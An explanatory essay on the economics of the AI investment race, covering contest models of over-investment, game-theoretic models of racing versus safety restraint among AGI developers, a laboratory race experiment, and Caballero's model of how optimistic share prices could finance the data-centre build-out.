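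In some models, a company's spending doesn't depend on what it expects its rivals to do. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) applies a model of people's schooling to the training of chatbots. If returns rise exponentially with a chatbot's skill, firms invest as much as they can, and for most of them the investment does not pay off. Spending then depends on how much investors are willing to provide.

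### The BIS model of the AI race

Rungcharoenkitkul, an economist at the BIS, applied contest theory to the AI build-out in *The AI investment race*, a working paper published in July 2026. In his model, companies compete over time for a few dominant positions. They can pay for construction with debt and circular financing, and their hardware is specialised, so they can sell it only at a heavy discount in a bust. He calibrated the model to company accounts and disclosed deals.

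In what he describes as a conservative baseline, companies invest about 1.5 times the socially efficient amount. They invest about three times that amount when demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices attract little extra use. In that case, a new data centre mostly takes work from existing ones instead of serving people who would otherwise have gone without. If these ratios applied to the $755 billion that Wachter and Wachter forecast for five companies in 2026, the excess would be about $250 billion at the lower ratio or $500 billion at the higher one. These amounts are only a guide to scale, because the model describes a whole race rather than a single year.

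Companies spend less in total when more of them can win. *The AI investment race* cites a 1996 paper in which Derek Clark and Christian Riis extended the Tullock contest to several winners. In their version, a raffle picks the winners one at a time from those who have not yet won. If four companies compete for a total of $100 billion, their combined spending is $75 billion when one company takes it all, $58 billion when two share it equally, and $36 billion when three do. Jassy's forecast that six to eight similar frontier models will coexist therefore implies that competition will waste much less money than if only one or two companies survive, as is commonly feared.

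Rungcharoenkitkul also found that the rush to commit early makes a bust more likely. The four-company contest shows why a company would want to rush. If one company can commit to a budget before the others choose, its best choice is $41.7 billion, more than twice what it would otherwise spend. The other three cut back to $13.9 billion each, and total spending rises from $75 billion to $83.3 billion. The early mover's expected profit rises from $6.25 billion to $8.3 billion, while each rival's falls to $2.8 billion. Every company would like to move first, but by committing early they all give up the chance to see how demand develops before they build.

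In the model, a disappointment causes larger losses when companies have more debt. If a company must sell chips to repay its lenders, the natural buyers are other AI companies, which are likely to be short of cash at the same time, so prices fall further. One firm's failure can also spread. If an AI lab collapsed, for example, a hyperscaler that had invested in it could lose both the value of its stake and the lab's orders for computing. In the paper's network analysis, failures spread more easily when the financial links are concentrated among fewer firms.

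The BIS used the same model in its annual report to compare two scenarios, with total commitments of between $2 trillion and $4.5 trillion from 2025 to 2030. AI brings in all the expected revenue in the first scenario, while in the second its productivity is half what companies expected and some of the financing unwinds. As commitments rise, the sector's revenue after capex and debt service falls, and it could become negative in adverse scenarios.

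In the working paper's model, the boom lasts only if the technology turns out to be highly productive. Expectations can start the boom and competition can enlarge it, but neither can replace the revenue needed to sustain it.

The model assumes that companies are in a contest, so its estimates are not evidence that they are. In passages quoted in PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust*, Rungcharoenkitkul calls the potential demand for AI services "clearly vast" and worries about excess only "to the extent that contest motives also shape investment decisions". The factors of 1.5 and three therefore measure how much contest motives would distort investment if they matter as much as the model assumes.

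The economic model in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) leads to the opposite conclusion, that the race to develop better AI models involves too little investment from society's point of view. A developer that improves its model takes revenue from rivals, which encourages too much investment, but it also creates benefits that nobody pays it for, which encourages too little. The paper estimates that the revenue taken from rivals is only three quarters as large as the unpaid benefits. This estimate depends on a particular model of how customers choose and holds the developers' strategies fixed.

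Competition can also hurt the companies that build computing while benefiting everyone else. Suppose that $T billion of computing earns 20√T billion dollars in revenue, which four companies share in proportion to what each has built. They would make the largest joint profit, $100 billion, by building $100 billion of computing. Competing separately, they build $306 billion and make a joint profit of $44 billion. For customers and companies together, though, the best amount is $400 billion, where the price of computing has fallen to its cost, so the public would gain from more building even though shareholders could correctly complain that the companies had overbuilt.

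### Racing for a prize that nobody should want

In the contests above, winning is good for the winner. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, drop that assumption for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm in their model divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed. Naudé, Gries and Dimitri had similarly modelled the AGI race as an innovation contest whose winner-takes-all prize may make AGI less safe.

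Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors identify a critical market size above which firms race to achieve AGI even though its expected value to them is negative. In smaller markets, firms can expect to gain from achieving it.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI would earn its developer $100 billion, but has a 20% chance of instead causing a catastrophe as bad for each company as losing $150 billion. The expected prize is $80 billion, and each company's expected harm is $30 billion, whoever wins. With two equally matched companies, each expects to win $40 billion, for a net gain of $10 billion. With four, each expects to win $20 billion, for a net loss of $10 billion. All four would prefer that nobody built AGI, but a company that dropped out would still face the $30 billion of expected harm, with no chance of the prize. The critical size in this example is between two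 and three companies. In the paper's model, the danger also rises with the number of companies, because they neglect safety more when there are more of them.

UChicago Harris (2026) quotes Dziuda's explanation of why such firms continue: "Because other firms are racing." In the example, however, a company would continue even if it expected all the others to quit, since it could then expect to gain $50 billion by itself. The belief that rivals will race is therefore not self-fulfilling. Expectations about rivals would determine whether a company continued only if the danger were great enough to make even a sole winner worse off.

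In the model, if a company can credibly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down as well. In the Tullock contest, they would spend more instead. If one of four companies competing for $100 billion cut its budget from $18.75 billion to $10 billion, the other three would raise theirs to about $20.4 billion each, cancelling more than half of the reduction. A company that wants to lead by example therefore needs to know whether its rivals care about safety as well as winning.

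In the model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they can make it safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many.

### What could make rivals' spending contagious

Some features of AI could still lead a company to spend more when it expects its rivals to, and scarcity is probably the most important in 2026. If Microsoft expects Amazon and Google to reserve most of next year's chips, it has reason to order its own now, even if its forecast of demand has not changed. The BIS warned that temporary shortages of chips, electricity and grid equipment could amplify over-investment by leading firms to lock in future capacity through long contracts.

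Rivals' orders also raise prices. Chia Der Jiun, the head of Singapore's monetary authority, said in May 2026 that the race had led to competition for scarce chips and energy and raised the unit cost of computing, TechNode Global reported. Capex can therefore rise because companies expect one another to buy, even if suppliers deliver no more chips. But the higher costs also discourage some purchases, and companies have less reason to hoard once suppliers expand.

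Minimum scale could work in a similar way. A supplier will build a chip factory or a power plant only if it expects enough orders to cover the fixed cost, so one company's orders can make computing cheaper or easier to obtain for its rivals. This matters most at the start of a build-out. Once suppliers have more orders than they can fill, a rival's extra order mainly makes the queue longer.

Scale could also matter to customers. If they consider only the best models, a company has to keep up with the leader or earn almost nothing. Take the extreme case in which the highest spender always wins a $100 billion prize. If a rival spends $60 billion, the best reply is to spend slightly more, and the same is true for any amount below $100 billion. Once the rival spends $100 billion, it is better to quit. No pair of fixed budgets is stable, because one company would always want to change its own.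 In equilibrium, each of the two companies chooses its budget at random, and together they spend an average of $100 billion, compared with $50 billion in the raffle. A winner-take-most market thus gives a company more reason to raise its spending when it expects its rival to, and it wastes more money. But in this example there is no second equilibrium in which both companies spend less because each expects the other to.

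How closely AI resembles such a market depends on whether leads last. RAND, a research organisation, modelled competition between blocs of countries and found that an early advantage compounds under some conditions until rivals cannot catch up, while under others the blocs converge. The evidence for companies is mixed. The OECD finds that the market for foundation models, the general-purpose models that labs train, has been dynamic over the past three years, but that positions in concentrated segments such as hardware may become entrenched.

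Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, think the cost of switching between AI applications will most likely let today's leading coalitions stay dominant even against better products. That would reward a company for winning customers early. But a technical lead seems to fade quickly. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates that a version of a model loses about 96% of its value in a year. A company that falls behind may therefore be able to return with the next generation of models, which makes the fear of permanent exclusion a weaker reason to match rivals' spending.

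Data centres compete for the same customers, which is the main reason a company might spend less when it expects its rivals to spend more. If rivals build enough to bring down the price of computing, each company has less reason to add more. The higher prices on Oracle's renewed contracts suggest that this had not yet happened by September 2026. While computing is that scarce, a rival's expansion threatens a company's supply of chips more than its sales, so the company has reason to order sooner. It would have reason to cancel orders if a rival expanded during a glut.

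## Can racing and restraint both be stable?

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, each company chooses only once how to divide its resources between speed and safety. If companies can watch one another and change speed at any time, the threat of retaliation may hold them back. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when that threat is enough to stop two profit-seeking companies from racing if doing so endangers both. They found that racing and restraint are both equilibria when the danger is in a middle range, so what each company expects of the other can decide which one occurs.

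### A race against a safety threshold

In the model, two companies each choose a speed between zero and one, which they can change at any time. A year at full speed adds one unit of capability. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research or public institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, below full speed. Racing means developing at full speed, while pacing means developing at speed g so that capability stays level with the threshold.

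There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen, and its hazard, or rate per year, stays the same or rises as the distance grows. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits, whichever of them crossed the threshold. A pause does not remove the danger immediately, because systems already above the threshold remain dangerous until safety catches up.

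Before a disaster, a company with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βB)

Each unit of a company's own capability raises its profit by a proportion of roughly α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers that profit by a proportion of roughly β. Since α is larger than β, both companies earn more if both advance. Development costs nothing in the model, so the model is about how fast companies advance, and it doesn't include capex or investors.

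### What racing and pacing are worth

Suppose α − β is 0.05, safety advances at a speed of 0.4, and companies discount future profits at 0.10 a year. The two companies start level with each other and with the safety threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 a year with no danger, so each company's future profits are worth

1 / (0.10 − 0.02) = 12.5

times its current annual profit. If both race forever, profits grow at 0.05 a year, but the companies face a hazard λ, which in this example is the same at any distance above the threshold. A yearly risk of losing everything has the same effect as a higher discount rate, so racing is worth

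1 / (0.10 − 0.05 + λ)

At a hazard of 0.03 a year, racing is also worth 12.5. At 0.05 it is worth 10, a fifth less than pacing.

This comparison shows which outcome both companies would prefer, but neither can choose for both. To find the equilibria, Fudenberg and Koh asked whether either company could gain by changing only its own speed.

In their "pacing profile", companies that are level on the threshold both pace, and a company that falls behind races until it catches up. A company that breaks away therefore gains no lead, because its rival speeds up at once, and all it achieves is to turn joint pacing into joint racing. Pacing is an equilibrium if it is worth at least as much as racing, which requires

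λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

In the "racing profile", both companies race whatever happens, and a company could depart from it only by slowing down alone. That reduces the danger only if the company is ahead, since a company that is level with a racing rival cannot stop the rival from pushing the frontier forward. A leader that paces on the threshold while its rival races gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth for as long as it does so, and avoids the hazard λ. Racing is therefore an equilibrium only if

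λ ≤ (1 − g)α

The second cutoff is higher because a company loses more growth by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. Slowing down reduces the growth a company gets from its own capability, and the company regains part of that loss only if its rival slows down too. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.05, the cutoffs are 0.03 and 0.06.

| Hazard per year while racing | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | Which profiles are equilibria |
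|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16.7 | 12.5 | Racing only |
| 0.03 | 12.5 | 12.5 | Both |
| 0.05 | 10.0 | 12.5 | Both |
| 0.06 | 9.1 | 12.5 | Both |
| 0.08 | 7.7 | 12.5 | Pacing only |

The payoffs are equal at the lower cutoff, but comparing them does not identify the upper one. At a hazard of 0.05, both companies would be better off pacing, but racing is still an equilibrium. When the hazard rises with distance, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value.

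### Why expectations decide in the middle

Between the cutoffs, a company does best to pace if it expects its rival to pace, and to race if it expects its rival to race regardless. The technology, profits and danger are the same in both cases, and each expectation produces the behaviour that confirms it, so the middle region meets the test for a self-fulfilling belief. Below this region, even two companies that trusted each other completely would race, because each could gain by it.

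The distance between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so the middle region is wider when a rival's progress does more damage. If rivals did not hurt each other, the region would shrink to a single point.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which one company is on the threshold and its rival is slightly behind. If the leader expects the rival to pace once it has caught up, the leader slows down, lets it catch up, and both then pace permanently. If the leader expects the rival to keep racing, slowing down would bring only a short period of safety, and the leader would lose its lead. It therefore races immediately, which earns it 0.3448 times its initial annual profit, only 1.5% more than the 0.3396 times it would earn by slowing down until the rival catches up.

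In the middle region, companies can sustain permanent pacing by threatening to race forever if any company stops pacing. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

Companies can also start restraint too late. If they are above the threshold, under the pacing profile they pause until safety catches up, giving up growth while the danger continues. In the example, with a hazard of 0.05, two evenly matched companies would pause for up to about 3.7 years. If safety needed longer than that to catch up, both would keep racing, even though they would have paced if they had started at the threshold.

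Faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs, because racing gives a company less extra growth over pacing but is still dangerous. But Fudenberg and Koh find that where the hazard rises steadily with distance from zero, a racing equilibrium survives at some levels of danger even if safety advances at almost full speed.

### Hidden leads

AI companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed delay before a new capability earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival. The delay lets a company race in secret while its rival paces.

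A company that cheats gains more the longer its rival takes to notice. With α at 0.10 and β at 0.05, its profits grow at 0.08 a year during this lag, compared with 0.05 if both raced. Each year of lag also gives it a lead of 0.6 units, which the rival can never close because both companies move at full speed once it notices. That lead makes the cheating company's profits about 3% higher for as long as no disaster occurs.

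| Hazard per year while racing | Longest lag at which pacing lasts |
|---|---|
| 0.031 | 5 months |
| 0.035 | 2.2 years |
| 0.04 | 4.8 years |
| 0.05 | 12.5 years |
| 0.06 or more | any lag |

These lags seem comfortably long only because everything in the example happens slowly. If profit growth, danger and discounting were all ten times as fast, the tolerable lags would be a tenth as long.

Joint racing remains an equilibrium outcome at every lag, however great the danger, because a company that is level with a racing rival cannot make the world safer by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker definition of equilibrium here, which does not require every threat to be believable. They conclude that companies can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before release. Their companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), examines how the speed of monitoring and beliefs about a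 rival's rationality affect a race in which stopping is irreversible.

### Impatience and pressure from investors

If the hazard is constant, neither cutoff depends on the discount rate, so impatience doesn't affect them. Impatience does matter if the hazard grows during the race, because a company that races then gets most of the growth before it faces most of the danger. The less it cares about later years, the more attractive racing looks.

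Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by half a percentage point with each year of racing. At a discount rate of 0.10, the effective hazard is 0.042, and pacing is worth 12.5 against 10.9 for racing. If the companies are less patient, with a discount rate of 0.20 and everything else unchanged, the effective hazard falls to 0.025. Racing is then worth slightly more than pacing (5.7 against 5.6), and the pacing equilibrium disappears.

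Fudenberg and Koh do not discuss investors, so any lesson about them is an inference. A company whose shareholders want quick results, or that must raise money again within a year, might act as though it had a high discount rate. It could then be unable to sustain restraint that it would have chosen with patient owners, even if nobody's opinion of AI or of the rival had changed.

If the leader could raise capital more cheaply than the laggard, both α and β in the model would be higher. Raising each by 0.05 would leave the lower cutoff at 0.03 but move the upper one from 0.06 to 0.09, so companies could remain stuck in a race at higher levels of danger. Secret racing would also become more rewarding, so at a hazard of 0.05 the longest tolerable lag would fall from 12.5 years to 4.6. Both effects depend on the simplification of treating access to funding as profit.

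### When shared ruin does not deter

Other researchers have reached a much bleaker conclusion from the same concern about a disaster that hurts everyone. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, models two players, such as the United States and China, that must decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the leader keeps most of a prize V while the follower gets a share S. Otherwise both suffer a loss D. Their expected payoffs are

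Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. The size of the disaster therefore does not affect the choice between leading and following.

Suppose the prize is 100, the chance of safety is 80%, each player would lose 500 in a disaster, deployment costs 10, and the follower gets none of the prize. The leader expects 80 − 100 − 10, or −30, and the follower expects −100, so leading is better by 70. If the disaster were twice as bad, the payoffs would be −130 and −200, and leading would still be better by 70. With the original loss of 500, a player prefers leading to following whenever the prize exceeds 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only when the prize exceeds 137.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A worse disaster widens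 it by raising only the upper limit.

A player can have more reason to race if it thinks its rival is less careful. If it believes its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, leading has an extra benefit of 0.1 × 500, or 50, because it would keep the less careful rival from going first. Both players can believe this about each other, although they cannot both be right. Tan expects a "warning shot", a serious but limited AI accident, to speed up such a race if all it does is persuade the players that a disaster would be worse than they thought.

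Tan's result depends heavily on comparing deployment with a follower's payoff that assumes the rival has deployed. The loss cancels only for a player that expects its rival to deploy. In the example, a player that expected its rival to wait would be choosing between −30 from deploying and zero if neither deployed, so it would wait too.

Tan addresses this point in a revision of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their players choose before the race begins, while his are already racing and take it as given that the opponent is speeding up. Tan therefore assumes a fixed belief about the rival, whereas Fudenberg and Koh let that belief vary.

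The models also differ in how much a lead is worth. In Tan's model, the follower gets almost nothing and has no later chance to recover, so a threat to respond after the event is useless. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower keeps earning and can catch up if the leader slows down, which makes both retaliation and reconciliation possible. In both models, a company that is level with a rival certain to keep racing cannot reduce the danger by itself, and it races too.

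Tan's remedies would change the payoffs by making whoever deploys first liable for more of the damage or by sharing the prize. If the prize were split equally in the example, the leader would expect −70 and the follower −60, so each would rather follow. Tan is less confident than Fudenberg and Koh about transparency. A leader that can see its rival is years behind has time to be careful, but a laggard that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system.

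Public estimates of the danger give some reason to doubt that profit alone would hold companies back. Tan cites estimates of about 20% for catastrophic failure from Amodei and Elon Musk, and a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes in a survey of AI researchers. Spread over ten years, these would be hazards of about 0.022 and 0.005 a year. Both are below the example's lower cutoff of 0.03, and the cutoff would be higher in an industry where capability raised profits faster. But a disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model is anything that permanently ends both companies' profits, not only extinction. The model also assumes that companies care only about profit, and managers who gave weight to everyone else's losses would accept restraint at a lower hazard.

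### Waiting for a rival to find out

So far, the only benefit of waiting has been improved safety. A company may also wait because its rival's launch will show whether the technology works. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two companies that can deploy now or test first and decide a period later. Deployment reveals whether a product is safe, while testing gives only an imperfect answer. A company can withdraw a product that turns out to be unsafe. The two products' risks are related because AI companies build their systems in similar ways. A company that deploys first wins a larger share of the later market.

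A simplified example shows how these forces can produce two equilibria. Suppose a product has a 70% chance of being safe, and launching it untested earns 10 in the first year if it is safe and loses 30 if it is not. An untested launch therefore loses 2 on average in that year. A year of testing would show whether the product is safe. If it is, each company earns 10 in the second year when both launched early or both waited. If only one launched early, it earns 12 and the latecomer earns 7.

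| Company's choice | Expected payoff if the rival tests first | Expected payoff if the rival launches now |
|---|---|---|
| Test first | 7.0 | 4.9 |
| Launch now | 6.4 | 5.0 |

If a company expects the other to test, it should test too, and if it expects the other to launch, it should launch. Both lose by launching early, and they do so only because each expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out, and find that such races greatly widen the range of conditions in which companies deploy too soon. If the early launcher would earn 14 in the second year instead of 12, launching alone would pay 7.8. Both companies would then launch regardless of what they expected, so reassurance would not help.

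The opposite problem, too much waiting, arises when tests are poor and the products are very similar. Each company then prefers the other to launch first, because that launch gives it reliable evidence about safety without the risk of going first. There can be too few early launches even for the companies' own good. Choi and colleagues find that as the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the outcome moves from premature launches to too much waiting. Eventually the risk is so high that nobody would launch early even if the companies acted together.

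Similarity between products therefore gives a company reasons both to wait and to launch early. A rival's launch is more informative when the products are similar, which favours waiting. But similar products are also more likely to both turn out safe, and that is when an early start is most valuable against a competitor. How a company responds to a rival's launch depends on which effect is larger. If the company would learn more from testing than from the rival's experience, the rival's launch makes it more eager to launch too.

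This model concerns releasing a product rather than building data centres. A company cannot withdraw a data centre as it can a product, and construction takes so long that the company spends much of the money before it can learn from a rival's experience.

### How people played a race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants compete in a race of this general kind. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the opponent did. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, for an average of nine rounds.

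At the end, a player who won or tied faced a risk of a setback. The risk grew with the fraction of rounds she had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reproduces the game with language models as players, a setback wipes out both the prize and all earlier earnings. Each player's risk fell only on her, so holding back protected no one else, whereas a company that holds back in Fudenberg and Koh's model also protects others.

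The data did not support the main predictions, which the researchers had registered in advance. Participants played Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices.

The findings about competition come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern is that people responded to the opponent's last move. In the two fullest models, an opponent's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of playing Unsafe in the next round by about 1.8 or 1.9. For a player who was level in the race, this would raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 65%. People who began with Unsafe also tended to play it more often later.

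The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced her odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter in one model (p = 0.048) and a fifth in the other (p = 0.11). But when a player had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, a lead slightly increased her estimated odds of playing Unsafe again. Players also got ahead or fell behind through their own earlier choices rather than by assignment, so the comparison may partly reflect differences between cautious and aggressive people.

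Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated populations in which higher-earning strategies spread. When payoffs strongly influenced this spread, always playing Unsafe did best at a maximum risk of 10%. At 60%, the best strategy was to play Unsafe first and then respond to the opponent, and at 90% it was to play Safe first and then respond. In the simulation that best matched the participants' behavior, payoffs had much less influence and strategies changed at random more often.

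## Can optimistic share prices pay for a build-out that AI has not yet earned?

Revenue from AI covers only part of the cost of the race. Investors cover much of the rest, on terms that depend on how they value the companies. Their optimism could help to justify itself if high share prices lead to more data centres and those data centres raise the companies' later earnings.

### How a share price becomes a data centre

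Economists measure the incentive to build with Tobin's q, the market value of installed capital divided by the cost of replacing it. If investors value a data centre at $12 billion and a company can build one for $10 billion, q is 1.2 and each new data centre adds $2 billion of market value beyond its cost. If q is below 1, buying an existing data centre is cheaper than building one.

A high share price also makes it cheaper to raise money. Suppose a company has a billion shares and needs $10 billion. At $100 a share it must sell 100 million new shares, which leaves its existing owners with 91% of the company. At $200 it sells half as many, and they keep 95%. A high price also reassures lenders, because the company can sell shares to repay its debts. The company can use its shares to buy other companies too. An acquisition raises the price that people who build data centres can hope to sell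 them for, though it does not add a data centre by itself.

A company's existing owners can gain even from a bad investment if the company funds it by selling overpriced shares. Suppose a company has 1 billion shares that are really worth $100 each but trade at $200. It sells 50 million new shares for $10 billion and builds a data centre worth only $8 billion. The company is then worth $108 billion, or about $103 a share, so the old owners have gained $3 a share and the new owners have lost $97. The old owners would have gained almost $5 a share if the company had kept the cash. A high price is therefore a reason to sell shares, but it leads to construction only if managers are also optimistic or are afraid that investors would punish them for not building.

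Tobin's q is also a poor guide for a company with several businesses. Investors may value Alphabet far above the cost of its buildings and machines because of its search business, so its high q is weak evidence that one more data centre would be worth its cost. Hyperscalers have paid for most of their construction out of cash flow, so their share prices mattered less. That is changing as capex outgrows cash flow.

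### Three levels of capital

Ricardo Caballero, an economist at MIT, has built a model in which a temporary overvaluation pays for capital that stays in use after prices fall. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, describes a whole economy, in which workers spend their wages and capitalists own all the capital, including the AI. In the July 2026 version, the capital stock grows each year at the rate

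ψ ln q − δ

where δ is the share of capital that wears out and ψ measures how strongly construction responds to valuations. In his numerical example, δ is 5% and ψ is 0.4. Construction then just replaces what wears out when q is about 1.13. At a q of 1.20 the capital stock grows by 2.3% a year, and at 1.00 it shrinks by 5%.

Each extra machine normally earns less than the last because there are fewer workers per machine. AI can prevent this decline for a while because data centres can do work that people used to do. Firms can then add machines and machine labour in proportion, so income per unit of capital stays level until something, such as the supply of power, limits how much AI they can use.

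The second ingredient is a saving feedback. As AI takes over tasks, more income goes to capitalists, who save more as they get richer. They are therefore content with a lower return. In the long run, the interest rate they require is

ρ / (1 + θW)

where W is their wealth, ρ is their impatience and θ is the strength of their desire to hold wealth. With ρ at 7% and θ at 1, the required rate is 3.0% when W is 1.30 and 2.6% when W is 1.74.

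These two forces allow the same economy to settle at more than one level of capital. When firms first start to use AI in the example, a dollar of capital earns 8.90 cents a year, but capitalists would need 9.04 cents to maintain it. By the time firms have deployed all the AI they can, capital still earns 8.90 cents, but capitalists require only 8.68. Capital can therefore keep growing until its return falls to the rate they require. If θ were zero, capitalists would require 7% at any level of wealth, and the economy could settle at only one level of capital.

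| | Low | Threshold | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital stock | 1.15 | 1.28 | 1.53 |
| Interest rate | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| Workers' share of income | 66.7% | 65.0% | 62.3% |
| Wage (low level = 100) | 100 | 101.2 | 103.5 |

The economy can stay at the low or the high level indefinitely. If forecasts are correct, an economy that starts below the threshold returns to the low level, and one that starts above it can continue to the high level. Wages are higher at the high level, even though workers receive a smaller share of income, because each worker has more ordinary equipment to work with.

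Valuation q is 1.13 at both resting points, because that is its value whenever construction only replaces worn-out capital. If higher share prices push q above 1.13, it eventually falls back to that level, even if the build-out succeeds completely.

### The extra return that never arrives

An economy at the low level needs 11% more capital to reach the threshold. Share prices can jump in a day, but capital takes years to build. Caballero finds that no price path that investors forecast correctly leads from the low level to the high one. If prices started high enough to set off a boom, capitalists would eventually have to consume nothing or accumulate wealth forever without spending it. His proof assumes some conditions on the shape of the possible price paths, which he checks for the numerical example.

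Optimistic investors overestimate capital's return by x percentage points a year, so they pay more for it. This raises q above 1.13 and speeds up construction. In the example, overestimating the return by 0.29 percentage points a year is enough to make the high level reachable, provided the belief lasts.

The belief creates no new resources, so capitalists pay for the boom by consuming less. Even if they spent all their income on construction, capital in the example could grow by only about 2.5% a year, so reaching the threshold would take more than four years. Meanwhile, interest rates rise because investors expect high returns, although their actual returns are low.

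Meanwhile, investors learn. Each year brings evidence about the extra return, and on the path Caballero studies that evidence averages zero. After t years, the belief has fallen to

x(t) = x₀ / (1 + h₀t)

where x₀ is the initial belief and h₀ is the initial speed of learning. One way to read h₀ is that investors give their first opinion as much weight as 1/h₀ years of evidence. With x₀ at 6% and h₀ at 0.25, the opinion counts for four years. After four years of evidence it has half the total weight, so the belief has fallen to 3%. It takes another four years to fall to 2%, because each new year is a smaller part of everything investors have seen.

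Whether the boom succeeds depends on whether construction reaches the threshold before the belief becomes too weak to sustain it. Take a simplified race in which each percentage point of belief builds 4% of the missing capital a year. Investors must start with a belief of at least 2%, and the minimum falls in proportion to the capital already built, reaching zero at the threshold. An initial belief of 6% then has these results:

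| Learning speed h₀ | Time for the belief to halve | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 years | Reaches the threshold after 4.6 years |
| 0.25 | 4 years | Reaches the threshold after 7.3 years |
| 1 | 1 year | Collapses after 3.8 years with 38% of the capital built |

The dividing line is a learning speed of about 0.79, but stronger optimism can make up for faster learning. If investors started with a belief of 12%, the boom would reach the threshold after seven years even with h₀ at 1. In Caballero's full model, capitalists' consumption cannot fall below zero, so above a certain learning speed no amount of initial optimism is enough.

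His own example has the same pattern. With an initial belief of 5%, the build-out succeeds when h₀ is 0.05 and fails when h₀ is 1. In the second case, the belief stays above the minimum for a long time, taking about 16 years to fall to 0.29%. But a weak belief lifts share prices only slightly, and construction becomes too slow to reach the threshold.

### What remains after prices fall

If investors lose the last of their false belief after capital has passed the threshold, prices settle at a level that the capital's real income supports, and construction continues until the economy reaches the high level. If they lose it before capital reaches the threshold, prices drop suddenly and construction no longer keeps up with wear. The economy then gradually returns to the low level as owners let their data centres run down.

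In the model, workers' wages never fall below where they started, even if the boom fails, and they end up higher if it succeeds. Capitalists take the risk, since they bought at inflated prices and cut their consumption to pay for the construction. Workers would fare worse after a crash in a model with unemployment or bank failures.

A large fall in AI share prices would not by itself show that the build-out had failed, because prices also come down after a success. A better indicator would be whether companies kept replacing worn-out chips and adding new ones after share prices fell.

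Caballero's May version shows that faster obsolescence, government deficits or higher borrowing costs can eliminate the high level, so optimistic investors would be building towards a level that did not exist. His test, applied to the July example, implies that the high level disappears if depreciation rises from 5% to about 5.2% a year, or if AI borrowers pay a permanent premium of 0.2 percentage points. For comparison, he cites an estimate that debt for Meta's Hyperion data centre carried a yield at least one percentage point above that of similar Meta bonds.

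These margins are thin partly because of the numbers Caballero chose, which he did not fit to data. In the example, q can rise at most about 7% above its resting level, which is tiny compared with real stock-market booms. If firms could deploy more AI before reaching their limit, the high level would survive larger shocks. The example shows that a boom could work this way, but not how close the AI build-out is to any threshold.

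The model also assumes that building more data centres does not change the evidence investors see about the extra return. In reality, more computing might produce better AI models and revive investors' confidence, or it might produce a glut that destroys that confidence sooner.

### What changed between January and July

In the first published version of Caballero's paper, from January, the argument was different: an economy at the low level has two possible futures, both consistent with rational expectations. It stays at the low level if everyone expects it to. If everyone becomes optimistic, share prices jump to a path that leads to the high level. The boom makes capitalists richer, their saving lowers interest rates, and the lower rates justify the prices. Investors forecast correctly throughout, so the high valuations are "not a symptom of irrational exuberance".

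That path exists only if construction responds to valuations at a moderate speed. If companies could build very easily, prices would stay close to the cost of construction and a boom would offer little gain. If building were very hard, prices would have to rise implausibly high to produce enough construction. Even without bad news about AI, a loss of confidence could move the economy to the path that leads back down, because investment would fall as the pessimists expected.

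The May version kept this account, but in Caballero's 11 June draft, rational investors who started at the low level would stay there, and a boom required a temporary overvaluation. The July version made investors' learning more explicit but kept that conclusion.

One likely reason for the reversal is a change in how the model treats consumption. In the January version, capitalists consumed more whenever their wealth rose, so a jump in share prices raised both consumption and investment. In the July version, they can consume only what is left after investment, and higher share prices give them no extra goods. They would therefore have to consume less from the start of a boom, which investors with accurate forecasts will not do.

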